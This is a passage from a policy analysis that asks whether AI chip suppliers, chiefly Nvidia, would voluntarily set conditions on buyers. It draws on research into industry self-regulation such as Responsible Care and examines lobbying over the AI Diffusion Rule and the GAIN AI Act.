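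The programmes also worked on officials and activists, who might have been expected to see through a modest offer more easily than voters. In a plain-language account for Stanford GSB (2019), Malhotra says the programmes work by signalling that companies are solving the problem themselves and that investment in onerous regulation is unnecessary. However, the experiments concerned the environment, and participants were responding to a description of a programme. Members of Congress who have spent two years arguing with Nvidia about China have firmer opinions, and they hear from opposing lobbyists who point out what a voluntary promise leaves out.

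Voluntary action could also make a law more likely. In *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, Dana and Nadler (2019) studied practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs. They compared the hypothesis that corporate action reduces public support for a law with the hypothesis that it increases support. The second could apply to chips. The industry called security features for chips unproven when it opposed a tracking bill, and a supplier that later makes customers run location-reporting software weakens that objection. In the formula, *q* would then be higher than *p*, and a company that wanted only to stop the law should not adopt the measure.

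### Whether voluntary rules change what companies do

Even a voluntary rule that satisfies lawmakers may not change conduct. The best-known test concerns Responsible Care, a programme that the American chemical industry's trade association created in October 1989. A disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands in 1984, and polls showed that the public blamed the whole industry for individual companies' failures. The association's members had to adopt codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to reduce waste, for example, but did not specify an amount.

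King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with non-members using the emissions reports that US factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. Of these companies, 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 by 1996. Members were large, so they owned about a third of the facilities. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level predicted by its size and line of business.

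Companies with higher emissions than their peers were more likely to be members of the programme. Membership didn't make them improve faster, and in the main analysis they improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. But that test has little power, because only companies that joined or left during the period inform its estimate of membership's effect. The safer conclusion is that the programme showed no benefit for its members' emissions, and it is doubtful that the programme made them worse.

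The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions did fall by nearly 50% over the period, and non-members began to improve faster after the programme started. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it. An outsider who looked only at the industry's total emissions, or only at its codes, could easily have judged the programme a success.

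Enforcement was weak. Companies assessed their own progress, outside checks weren't required, and the association had not expelled anyone for falling short. A board member described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) identifies the general problems as adverse selection, moral hazard and free-riding. Here, poor performers join to improve their reputation, members skimp on work that nobody checks, and everyone else benefits from the industry's better reputation without contributing to it.

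King and Lenox contrast this with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that an earlier study by Joseph Rees credits with greatly reducing the risk of accidents at American reactors. The institute had fewer companies to supervise, and they competed less. Its voluntary oversight worked because it could also pass its findings to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government body with compulsory powers. It did so twice, and in one of those cases the commission ordered a shutdown.

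Responsible Care later became stricter. By 2002 the industry had replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King concludes that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, usually with third parties to check compliance. Jennifer Nash surveyed American trade associations' environmental codes and found that such codes arose only in industries that the public and government saw as lacking self-control, untrustworthy or inherently unsafe.

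These findings support the pressure reading's account of when voluntary rules appear. They also give some support to the unwillingness reading, because companies that formally adopted Responsible Care did no better in practice than companies that hadn't. A chip supplier's announcement of a new condition is therefore weak evidence of willingness until it is clear who checks compliance and what happens to a customer that violates the condition.

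### Where chips differ from chemicals

Nvidia's dominance weakens the comparison. Hundreds of chemical companies shared one reputation, so each was tempted to leave the expense of improving it to the others. King and Lenox note that a very large company such as Du Pont may have reason to act whatever the rest do, because it gets so much of the benefit. That applies even more to a company that designs most of the world's AI chips. Nvidia can also write its own contracts, whereas antitrust rules often limit how far companies can punish one another for breaking a collective agreement. And if voluntary programmes persuade lawmakers best when a whole industry joins, Nvidia could achieve much of that effect alone. But it has no fellow members to embarrass it if it does a poor job.

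When a supplier has more orders than chips, turning away a doubtful customer may cost it almost nothing, because someone else will buy the same chips at the same price. The cost of the condition, *V*, is then low, so a small threat is enough to justify it. When chips are plentiful, a supplier that turns the customer away loses the whole profit on the sale. In the dispute over the GAIN AI Act, people disagreed about how scarce chips are, and scarcity may vary by product and month. A condition that a supplier adopts during a shortage is weak evidence that it would keep the condition once it needed the customer.

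Most of the evidence on chemicals also concerns what companies did at their own plants. Two of Responsible Care's codes did come close to a buyer condition, asking members to audit the environmental performance of their suppliers and customers and to provide training where necessary. But King and Lenox measured factory emissions, which can't show whether members carried out those audits or ever refused to supply a customer that did badly. They had unusually good data because American factories report their toxic releases publicly, and they warned that a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries. Nobody publishes a comparable register of where AI chips are and who is using them.

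### What each reading predicts

The simple formula leaves out any benefit, *B*, that a supplier might gain from a condition even when no law is in prospect, such as its customers' trust or a lower risk of prosecution. With *B* included, the supplier adopts the condition when *B* + (*p − q*)*L* is greater than *V*. On the bad-law reading, *B* alone sometimes exceeds *V*. On the pressure reading, the threat of a law usually has to make up the difference. The unwillingness reading implies that *V* is greater than the whole sum whenever a condition would greatly reduce the supplier's sales or freedom.

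| Reading | When voluntary conditions appear | How strict they are | Whether they last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwillingness | Rarely, and mainly where they cost few sales | Vague terms, self-reporting, few penalties | They lapse or go unenforced, even while a law is still possible |
| Bad law | Also when no law is close, for example after a supplier learns of a particular risk | Matched to the risk, even at the cost of some sales | They continue after the threat of a law has passed |
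| Pressure | When a law is likely and the condition could make it less so | Just strict enough to weaken support for the law, and stricter as the threat grows | They weaken after a bill fails |

The unwillingness and pressure readings both predict few costly conditions in quiet periods. When a law is likely, of the two, only the pressure reading predicts that suppliers will give up substantial sales. The bad-law and pressure readings are hardest to tell apart when a law is likely and easiest in a quiet period. Even in a quiet period, a government may have offered the supplier publicity or another favour in return for a condition, as in the programmes Lyon describes. Such a condition therefore supports the bad-law reading only if the government offered no favour of that kind.

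It also matters whether the threatened law passed. If Congress passes a law that covers the same ground, a supplier that drops its own condition may only be removing a duplicate. If the bill fails and the supplier then relaxes the condition, that is much stronger evidence that the supplier set it because of the threatened law. A condition that survives the bill's failure is more ambiguous than the table suggests, because lawmakers can bring the bill back the next year, and a supplier that expects this has reason to keep the condition.

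## The AI Diffusion Rule: did suppliers object to the caps or to the conditions?

The chipmakers' first campaign was against the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration announced on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. The rule capped chip exports to most countries, but a data-centre operator could avoid the cap by accepting many security and reporting conditions. Chip suppliers opposed the whole rule, and their stated reasons help show whether they objected to the caps or to the conditions.

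### How the rule worked

BIS counted chips by total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing power. Under the rule's text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a buyer outside the embargoed countries could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. Finance News Network's *Trump to scrap Biden-era AI chip export curbs* puts this small-order exemption at about 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At the same rate, the cap of 790 million TPP for most countries equals about 50,000 H100s per country.

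The rule sorted countries into three tiers. The top tier was the United States and 18 partners, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan. Companies based in these countries could receive chips there without a licence once they had signed a certificate promising not to pass the chips to prohibited users. The bottom tier was China, Russia and other embargoed countries, plus Macau, and BIS would by default refuse licences for them. Every other country was in the middle tier, including India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland. BIS would by default approve licences for a middle-tier country until exports there reached the country's cap for 2025 to 2027, and would then refuse them. A government that gave Washington assurances could get its country's cap raised to as much as double.

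An operator could go beyond its country's cap by becoming a "validated end user", meaning a buyer that BIS had approved in advance. There were two versions of this status:

- Universal status was for companies headquartered in the top tier, and allowed them to build in any country outside the bottom tier. They could place no more than 25% of their AI computing power outside the top tier, and no more than 7% in any one country there. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.
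- National status was open to companies from the top and middle tiers, but they needed a separate approval for each country. Each company had its own limit per country, which rose from the equivalent of about 40,000 H100s in early 2025 to about 320,000 in 2027.

Chips sold to operators with either status did not count against the host country's cap, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*.

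Approval came with conditions on buyers. Operators could not have ties to certain foreign military and intelligence bodies, and had to stop depending on advanced chips made by companies from bottom-tier countries. An accredited outside assessor had to certify their security every year. They had to vet their staff, report twice a year on the chips they held, and keep records that BIS could inspect. The rule also banned windows in the core server areas. Applicants for national status also had to list their customers and explain how they could verify that chips had not left the country, for example by timing signals to nearby servers.

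Some conditions covered what operators did with the chips. Operators could not train the most advanced closed models in a middle-tier country without permission. They also had to ensure that nobody used the chips for censorship, unlawful surveillance or other repression, which was the closest the rule came to a condition on how a buyer deploys AI.

BIS wrote these conditions, and approved operators would have been accountable to BIS for meeting them. A chip supplier had the much smaller duty of collecting signed certificates from buyers who used the licence exemptions and helping approved operators plan secure shipments. A supplier would therefore have known which buyers had met the government's standard, without having to set or enforce a standard of its own.

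### An example in Poland

Suppose a Polish company wanted 60,000 H100s for a data centre in Warsaw by the end of 2025. The small-order exemption allowed 1,700 chips a year, so filling the order that way would have taken 35 years.

The company could have applied for an ordinary licence. But Poland's cap was about 50,000 H100s up to the end of 2027, shared among all buyers in Poland who needed a licence. Even if the company had received the whole allowance, it would have been 10,000 chips short.

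With national status, its own limit at the end of 2025 would have been about 100,000 H100s. It could have bought all 60,000 and left all of Poland's cap for others. In return, it would have had to meet the security, staffing and reporting conditions, and the Polish and US governments would have needed an arrangement with each other. If it later wanted a data centre in Switzerland, it would have had to apply again.

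An American cloud company with universal status could have built in Warsaw too. If it owned the equivalent of a million H100s worldwide, the 7% limit would have let it put 70,000 of them in Poland.

Nvidia would have sold more chips in Poland if operators there met the conditions. With the caps in place, meeting the conditions was a way to recover sales, so a supplier had reason to want the conditions to be easy to meet but little reason to want them removed.

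### What the opponents objected to

Technology trade associations objected to the rule before BIS had published any of its conditions. On 20 December 2024, a group of them wrote to the White House to express "profound concern" about reports of a coming rule, in a letter SIIA published as *Proposed Export Controls on Advanced AI Chips and Compute Framework* (2024). The chip industry's association, the SIA, and SEMI, which represents makers of chipmaking tools, also sent President Biden a letter of complaint, according to Virtualization Review's *Nvidia Blasts Biden AI Move, Lauds Trump Actions*.

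Nvidia responded on the day of the announcement with a statement by Ned Finkle, its vice president of government affairs. He called the rule a "200+ page regulatory morass" that officials had drafted in secret. He complained that it covered chips already found in gaming PCs, would do nothing for American security, and attempted "to rig market outcomes and stifle competition". The statement doesn't mention the country tiers, the approval route or any of the security conditions. Finkle praised the federal government for not "dictating the design, marketing and sale" of mainstream computers. That wording is broad enough to cover almost any rule about buyers, but his objection there is to the government dictating terms.

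The statement was unusually blunt for Nvidia, which had usually left such arguments to trade associations. *Nvidia lashes out at Biden's last-minute export controls on AI chips* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the company spent only $90,000 on lobbying in Washington in 2022 and $500,000 in 2023. The rule was important enough for Nvidia to speak for itself, and the company later compared the GAIN AI Act to the rule.

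BIS also invited formal comments, and the docket held 67 of them by mid-May 2025, according to the Federal Register (2025). The most useful for present purposes is from the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which filed 11 pages on 15 April. Much of its criticism was about the caps:

- Every middle-tier country got the same allowance, so Luxembourg could buy as much as India.
- A single large cloud company could use up a country's whole allowance, and buyers would rush to order early to block their competitors.
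- A replacement for a failed chip could count as a new chip.
- Unfinished chips cross several borders during manufacture, and BIS could count them each time. In the association's example, 0.9 million TPP of real computing power became 2.7 million on paper.

The association also wanted BIS to use its existing country groups instead of the new tiers. It complained that more than twenty NATO allies were in the middle tier, though the rule's top-tier list leaves out 19 of NATO's 32 members. Other comments dealt with conflicting definitions, extra record-keeping and the lack of consultation.

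The comments come closest to addressing the buyer conditions in two places. First, the association objected to universal status, arguing that it would create a "global oligopoly" of large cloud companies. It did not argue that the security standards were too strict. Second, BIS had excluded small orders sold through distributors from the exemption so that sellers would know who the end user was, and the association objected. It replied that a company supplying a data centre has to understand the centre's purpose, networking and power supply, and so typically knows the end user even when a distributor handles the sale.

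That reply is a significant concession from an industry that has also claimed not to know where its chips go. But the association was asking for an easier sales route, so it had a motive to make its members sound well informed. Knowing who runs a data centre is also different from knowing who rents the chips inside it, and the same document says that chip companies cannot control remote access.

It is less clear whether the cloud companies objected to the caps or to the conditions. Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle had all lobbied against the rule without success, according to a New York Times report cited in *Nvidia exec says the AI chipmaker 'looks forward' to Trump's return* (Dangor, 2025). Microsoft's lobbying alone doesn't show which provisions it wanted to change. Oracle's executive vice president, Ken Glueck, said that the tiers made no sense because they put Israel and Yemen in the same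 group, and that he expected the government to modify the rule "in a significant way", Finance News Network reported.

AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, told Congress in May 2025 that her company was "happy" to see the rule go, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). She asked for simple rules that "allow our allies to protect our technology". Of the suppliers' statements, hers comes closest to endorsing protective conditions, though she did not specify any.

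| Who objected | Caps and lost markets | Country tiers | Buyer security conditions | Process and complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Yes, in general terms | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Semiconductor Industry Association | Yes, in detail | Yes | Objected to who would benefit, not to the standards | Yes |
| Oracle | Yes, warned of Chinese competition | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
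| AMD | Wanted wide adoption of its products | Not mentioned | Favoured protecting the technology, named no condition | Yes |

The entries for Oracle and AMD are based on brief remarks in press reports, so "not mentioned" means much less for them than for an entry based on an 11-page legal comment.

### Who wanted to keep the rule, or parts of it

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, defended the rule as a way to keep the most advanced AI in the United States and allied countries while still letting the rest of the world get the hardware it needed, Dangor reported. BIS said a three-year schedule would also give the industry some predictability.

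The AI developer Anthropic supported the rule and asked the new administration to strengthen it. Its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) called the framework essential to competing with China and curbing chip smuggling. Anthropic's support doesn't show what suppliers would accept, because Anthropic uses chips but doesn't sell them, and an American developer had little to lose from caps on foreign buyers.

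Some critics did not ask for repeal. TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, wrote to the Commerce Secretary in March 2025 that export controls play a "vital role" and asked him to review the rule (TechNet's *Letter to Secretary Lutnick on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025)). The SIA asked for a "significant rethink". But the Information Technology Industry Council asked Congress to overturn the rule if Trump did not. Seven Republican senators also wanted it repealed because they thought it would drive customers to cheap Chinese substitutes.

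After the withdrawal, Senators Warren, a Democrat, and Rounds, a Republican, asked in a July letter that the replacement keep one of the buyer conditions, the provisions encouraging companies to hold most of their computing power in the United States (Warren and Rounds, 2025). Their letter shows that it was possible to ask for one part of the rule without defending the rest.

### Withdrawal and replacement

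The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, that it would not enforce the rule, which it called overly complex and bureaucratic. According to Finance News Network, officials had been considering direct deals with individual governments in place of the tiers, and one source said they might cut the small-order exemption from 1,700 chips to 500, which would have tightened the rule. According to the trade lawyers' summary in Mondaq, *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025), the administration also issued three guidance documents on 13 May, including a warning about the legal risk of using certain advanced Chinese chips. The older controls on China stayed in place.

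The Diffusion Rule formally remained in place for another 18 months. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office found that it was still legally in effect, and that the announcement that it would not be enforced was itself a rule that the Commerce Department should have submitted to Congress.

BIS sent a possible replacement to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* describes a draft whose requirements increased with the size of the project. Orders of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would get quick approval. Larger buyers would have to disclose their business activities and admit American inspectors. Buyers of 200,000 or more would need government-to-government assurances and would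 have to invest in American AI infrastructure. The draft relied more on conditions than on fixed national caps, but the investment requirement could have roughly doubled a buyer's costs, so a supplier that welcomed the draft's withdrawal might have objected only to that requirement.

The remote-access rule of November 2026 finally replaced the Diffusion Rule. It removed the worldwide licence requirement, the small-order exemption and the approval route for data centres, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). It added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, with exceptions for some buyers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS expects exporters to back up the know-your-customer checks with records of how a data centre checks its customers, and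 that an exporter shipping without a licence must tell the recipient that it will need permission if it later starts serving restricted users on a large scale. The national caps and the detailed standards for guards, staff and buildings were gone, but suppliers now had a larger role in checking buyers than the Diffusion Rule would have given them.

### What opposition to the package can show

Suppose the caps would have cost a supplier *C* and the conditions would have cost it *K*. *K* could be negative if the conditions helped the supplier, for instance by reducing smuggling scandals. Leaving aside the cost of campaigning, the supplier opposes the rule whenever *C* + *K* is greater than zero. If *C* is 10, it opposes the rule whether *K* is 3 or −3. The more the caps would have cost the supplier, the less we can infer from its campaign about its view of the conditions.

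Suppliers probably objected mainly to the caps. Nvidia earned more abroad than at home, and the SIA's most detailed objections were to the quantity limits. This is better evidence that suppliers opposed the rule as bad law than a campaign against security standards would have been. It doesn't rule out that they were unwilling to set conditions on buyers, because a supplier that disliked both the caps and the conditions would naturally have attacked the more expensive one first.

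Neither Nvidia's statement nor the SIA's comments proposed keeping the conditions and dropping the caps, and Su's remarks to Congress were too general to count as such a proposal. The SIA's principles for a new approach included simplicity, accurate data and continued American leadership in chips, but not security standards for buyers.

Offering to keep the conditions without the caps would have been harder than it sounds. Under the Diffusion Rule, operators accepted the conditions to escape the caps. Without the caps or some other restriction, a Polish company could have bought its 60,000 chips and ignored the security standards. To make the conditions binding, either BIS would have had to make them terms of an ordinary export licence, or suppliers would have had to write them into their contracts. A supplier that proposed using contracts would have been volunteering for work that the rule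 had given to BIS.

The silence may also have innocent explanations. The SIA described its comments as non-exhaustive, and the security standards fell mainly on data-centre operators, who could speak for themselves. An association also has to take positions that all its members can accept. By April 2025 the new administration was openly hostile to the Biden rule, so opponents had little need to offer a compromise. The pressure reading would also predict that suppliers would not offer one, since they expected to win without giving anything up.

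Still, the SIA could easily have added a sentence supporting the security standards, and TechNet's letter did support export controls in general. Chipmakers who were keen for their buyers to meet such standards would probably have said so. The omission is modest evidence that they were not keen, but it is almost no evidence that they would have refused.

The November 2026 rule comes closer to isolating *K*, because it has extensive buyer checks and no national caps. Nvidia's support for it is what one would expect if the company had objected to the caps in 2025. But by then the Megaspeed affair and the pending bills had given Nvidia far more reason to cooperate than it had in January 2025.

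## Priority for American buyers: opposing a duty Nvidia said it already met

The chipmakers next campaigned against the GAIN AI Act, which had no national caps. Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren proposed adding it to the annual defence bill in September 2025. It would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China and certain other countries. Nvidia replied that it never deprived American customers to serve anyone else. A company in that position should have been able to certify this easily, but Nvidia opposed the act until congressional negotiators left it out of the defence bill in December.

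### What an exporter would have had to certify

The bill changed several times, and people who disagreed about it were sometimes describing different versions, or different parts of the same one. The Congressional Record's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025) contains the amendment that Banks and Warren filed on 2 September. Under it, an exporter needed a licence to send advanced chips to any country outside three groups in the export regulations, which consist mostly of American allies and partners. For some destinations, the exporter also had to certify that:

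- it had announced the planned sale, including the price and quantity, and given Americans at least 15 business days to ask for the chips on the same terms;
- it had given preference to any Americans who asked;
- it had no backlog of American requests for the same chip or a comparable one, and could not foresee the sale causing a backlog or reducing production capacity for Americans;
- it was not offering foreign buyers better prices or terms than Americans.

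BIS would have had to refuse any licence application that lacked the certificate. The requirement covered countries under a comprehensive US arms embargo, and any country that the Director of National Intelligence judged to be hosting, or intending to host, a military or intelligence facility linked to an embargoed country. An exporter could not have worked out the full list of countries from the bill.

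Tom's Hardware's *'Doomer science fiction'* (2025) reported that Americans would come ahead of buyers in allied countries such as Britain, whereas Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) said exports to allies would be unaffected. Under the bill as filed, ARI was right about allies in the exempt groups, but the industry also had a point, because exporters would have needed new licences for many countries that were neither exempt nor under an embargo. John Neuffer (2025), president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, told congressional leaders on 5 September that the bill would extend restrictions to more than 140 new countries.

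The amendment's opening statement of policy added to the confusion. It was a "sense of Congress", an expression of opinion without legal force, and it favoured denying export licences for chips with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more, without naming a destination. Nvidia's H100 scores 16,000, so Tom's Hardware concluded that the company would be unable to sell it abroad. The binding clauses contained no such ban, though they did cover the weaker H20 because of its fast memory.

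The Senate passed its defence bill, which included a version of the GAIN AI Act, by 77 votes to 20 on 9 October, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). A legal summary on Mondaq says that version would also have required exporters to certify that foreign buyers would not use the chips to compete with American companies outside the buyers' home markets. This was a condition on how customers used their chips, but its purpose was commercial and unrelated to safety. Exporters would also have found it hard to sign honestly. A Chinese retailer might buy chips to run its domestic shopping site and start selling in Europe two years later, and Nvidia would have had no reliable way to rule that out.

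Two stand-alone bills followed, the U.S. House of Representatives' *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025) on 31 October and the U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025) on 6 November. Both left out the promise about foreign competition. The Senate bill also dealt with most of the complaints in Neuffer's letter.

| Neuffer's complaint | Amendment of 2 September | Senate bill of 6 November |
|---|---|---|
| It would restrict exports to many more countries | Licences for all countries outside the exempt groups | Licences only for buyers tied to countries of concern |
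| It would cover chips for gaming consoles | No exception | Excludes chips not designed or marketed for data centres |
| An American could halt a sale just by signalling interest | No duty to complete the purchase | The American must take material steps to buy within 15 business days |
| Normal production time could count as a backlog | "Backlog" left undefined | Only documented orders that are late by standard lead times |
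| Exporters would have to publish confidential terms | Notice must include price and quantity | No duty to publish customers' names, contract terms, delivery schedules or prices |

The House bill made most of the same changes but did not protect confidential terms. Both bills were broader than the September amendment in that they covered companies with headquarters or a parent company in a country of concern, wherever those companies took delivery.

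In return, they would have let a "trusted United States person" send chips to most of the world without some of the existing licences, provided it kept ownership and control of them. To qualify, a company would have had to protect its chips against diversion, keep at least half of its computing power in the United States, limit ownership from countries of concern to 10% and accept yearly audits or attestations. These conditions on buyers were much like those in the Diffusion Rule, and the exemption would have made it easier for Nvidia's large American customers to build abroad.

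### Three months of lobbying

Nvidia attacked the bill within two days of it appearing. In a statement of 4 September, which Tom's Hardware published, the company said the Diffusion Rule had been "based on doomer science fiction" and should not return. "Doomer" is a dismissive word for people who fear that AI could destroy humanity. The label does not suit the bill, which is about waiting times for chips and mentions start-ups and universities but no AI catastrophe. Nvidia also accused "pundits" of feeding Congress fake news about chip supply.

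Nvidia said in a second statement that week, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says 'We never deprive American customers'*, that the United States would remain its largest market, and it called the bill "just another variation of the AI Diffusion Rule". Neuffer wrote that companies would find the certificate "virtually impossible" to sign. A supporter quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia Gain Support Before Senate Vote* (2025) called the same text "measured, technical, and time-sensitive".

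The White House sided with Nvidia. David Sacks, its adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, urged Senate Republicans to drop the measure, according to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). The administration wanted American chips to spread around the world and worried that the bill would conflict with its recent deals on sales to China. The government also had a financial interest in some of those sales, because it was to receive 15% of the revenue from them under the reported deal of August 2025.

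In the House, Republican John Moolenaar and Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi proposed a similar measure. Moolenaar's text, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), closely matched the Banks–Warren amendment but covered more chips. Mondaq noted that the proposal never reached a floor vote, so negotiators had a Senate provision with no House counterpart.

After meeting President Trump in Washington in early December, Huang told reporters that the bill was "even more detrimental to the United States" than the Diffusion Rule, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang steers Trump, Congress against AI chip limits*. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) treated the bill's removal as a victory for Nvidia. Nvidia probably deserves only part of the credit, since the White House also opposed the bill and the House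 text did not include it.

A year later, Banks claimed that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat his bill. The journalist Maggie Eastland reported the claim on 4 December 2026 without confirming it, and Banks is an interested party. Nvidia's public lobbying disclosures would not be enough to check the claim, because American companies must report their quarterly lobbying spending and the subjects they raise, but not how much they spent on each bill. An annual total near $5 million would also include Nvidia's lobbying on state AI laws and other export rules, and it would leave out the trade association's own spending. In 2023, Nvidia spent far less than $5 million on all its Washington lobbying.

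Even if Banks's figure is right, it is a poor measure of how much the bill worried Nvidia. The company sold $2.4 billion of less-advanced chips to China in the three months to October 2026, Eastland reported. At that rate, $5 million is less than five hours of sales. If the campaign lowered the bill's chances of passing by 20 percentage points, it was worth $5 million as long as the law would have cost Nvidia more than $25 million. Losing or delaying a single large order could cost that much, so Nvidia could sensibly have fought a duty it considered only a nuisance.

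### Where other companies stood

The leading AI developers, which buy or rent huge numbers of chips, mostly kept quiet. In autumn 2025, none had published a formal position on the bill, according to Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, openly supported export controls. Chris MacKenzie of ARI told Transformer that AI companies were afraid to speak because Nvidia could "move you to the back of the line". Some people suspected that Anthropic could risk annoying Nvidia because it also uses chips from Amazon and Google.

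MacKenzie was campaigning for the bill and gave no example of Nvidia punishing a customer. But if buyers do fear punishment, they believe Nvidia already chooses whom to serve first and could use that choice to influence their behaviour. A supplier with that much power could also enforce its own conditions.

The evidence on other companies is thinner. Briefly's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips*, a short news summary, lists Microsoft among the bill's supporters. That would fit Microsoft's interests, since it would have had first claim on chips that might otherwise go to China and could have applied for the trusted status. Amazon, also a cloud company, could have gained in the same way, but it makes AI chips too, so its interests were more mixed. AMD's interests were closer to Nvidia's, since the bill covered its MI308, but AMD had less at stake in China, and Nvidia led the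 lobbying.

These positions roughly match the companies' commercial exposure, but too few companies are on record to show that exposure alone determined their views. The link between funding and opinion is also loose among outside analysts. Brookings published one of the most detailed arguments against the bill, though it discloses donations from Amazon and Microsoft, both large chip buyers that the bill was supposed to help.

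### Was there a shortage?

The simplest explanation for Nvidia's opposition is that its claim about American customers was untrue. In August 2025 Huang told investors that "everything is sold out" and that AI start-ups were scrambling for capacity. Transformer reported that Nvidia later walked this back by distinguishing chip sales from cloud computing rentals. MacKenzie notes in *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA* that customers had booked Nvidia's Blackwell chips about 12 months ahead in late 2024. Gregory Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told Transformer that willing buyers had outnumbered chips since 2022, so every chip for China would have meant one fewer for a customer elsewhere.

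Some evidence also points against a shortage. Howell's commentary for CSIS quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, as saying in July 2025 that there were "more than enough chips" for the next couple of years. The technology analyst Paul Triolo argued that waits of several months are normal for advanced chips. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said in October 2025 that her company had been short of space or power rather than processors.

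Hood's remark and Huang's can both be true. Microsoft, one of the world's largest chip buyers, may have processors it can't plug in while a start-up without a long-term contract waits months for chips. The bill's sponsors said they wanted to help small businesses, start-ups and universities, so evidence from Microsoft doesn't show that the problem was imaginary.

Nvidia also made the narrower claim that selling the H20 to China had no effect on its supply of other chips. Brian McGrail of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund replied that the H20 uses the same components and factories as chips for Americans, so Nvidia could make more Blackwells instead. Nvidia's claim could have been true of the unsold H20s it had after the government began requiring licences in April 2025, since those chips were already made. But new H20s would have used capacity that could have gone to something else, so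 the claim could have been false for later orders.

Nvidia said that it never deprived American customers, which is a weaker claim than saying it always served them first. A supplier could fill every American order on schedule and still ship some chips abroad before filling the newest American order. It would not have deprived anyone in the ordinary sense, but it might have been unable to sign the certificate. The evidence about supply gives reason to doubt Nvidia's claim, especially as it applies to smaller buyers, but it doesn't show that the company was lying.

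### What priority would have cost

Serving Americans first would have cost Nvidia little in immediate sales. If it could make 100,000 identical chips in a quarter, while Americans wanted 110,000 and Chinese customers wanted 20,000, it might sell 90,000 at home and 10,000 in China without the bill. With the bill, it would sell all 100,000 at home. Its revenue would be the same because, under the September amendment, Americans who used their right of first refusal had to accept the price offered to the Chinese buyer.

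If Americans wanted only 70,000 chips, there would be enough left for China's 20,000 and the bill would again cost nothing.

The November bill could still cost Nvidia sales, because Nvidia sells different chips in different markets and a late American order for one chip could block the sale of another. Say a Chinese company orders 20,000 H20s that no American wants, while a start-up in Texas has a signed order for 500 Blackwell chips that is a month overdue. If BIS decided that the two chips used substantially similar production processes or supplies, Nvidia would have a backlog and could not sign the certificate required to sell the H20s.

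Signing the certification also carried legal risk. Both stand-alone bills called for penalties for misrepresentation, and both treated a company's statements to investors as part of what it knew about future backlogs. If Nvidia had just certified otherwise, Huang's remark that everything was sold out could have been used as evidence against it, so he would have had to be much more careful when he told shareholders that demand exceeded supply.

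Delay is a weaker explanation for Nvidia's opposition. Howell's commentary quotes Sacks calling bureaucratic delays "a gift for Huawei", but 15 business days matters little for a product that customers book a year ahead. It would matter more for chips in stock, which a Chinese buyer could otherwise expect to receive quickly.

Nvidia could also lose future sales by refusing Chinese customers, even if it lost nothing in the first quarter. A Chinese cloud company that can't rely on Nvidia may rewrite its software for Huawei's chips and never come back. Sacks mainly argued that keeping Chinese companies dependent on American chips mattered more than restricting sales, and on this point the White House's strategy matched Nvidia's commercial interest.

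Nvidia may have cared most about the precedent. It repeatedly compared the bill to the Diffusion Rule, and Neuffer called the bill "an unprecedented expansion in scope and intent" of export controls. Earlier controls concerned which chips were too dangerous to sell, while the bill would have let the government influence who received a commercial product first. A later Congress could have applied the same idea to more chips or more countries. The November Senate bill forbade officials to choose between competing American buyers, but it still gave American buyers priority.

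Redrafting can fix an undefined term or a leak of confidential prices, but not a company's objection to the principle. If chipmakers mainly disliked the drafting, their opposition should have softened after the November redraft. Huang was still calling the bill worse than the Diffusion Rule on 3 December, but he may have meant the October text, which was in the Senate's defence bill and required a nearly impossible promise about foreign competition. If he meant the November version, his remark would be strong evidence that the principle mattered more than the drafting.

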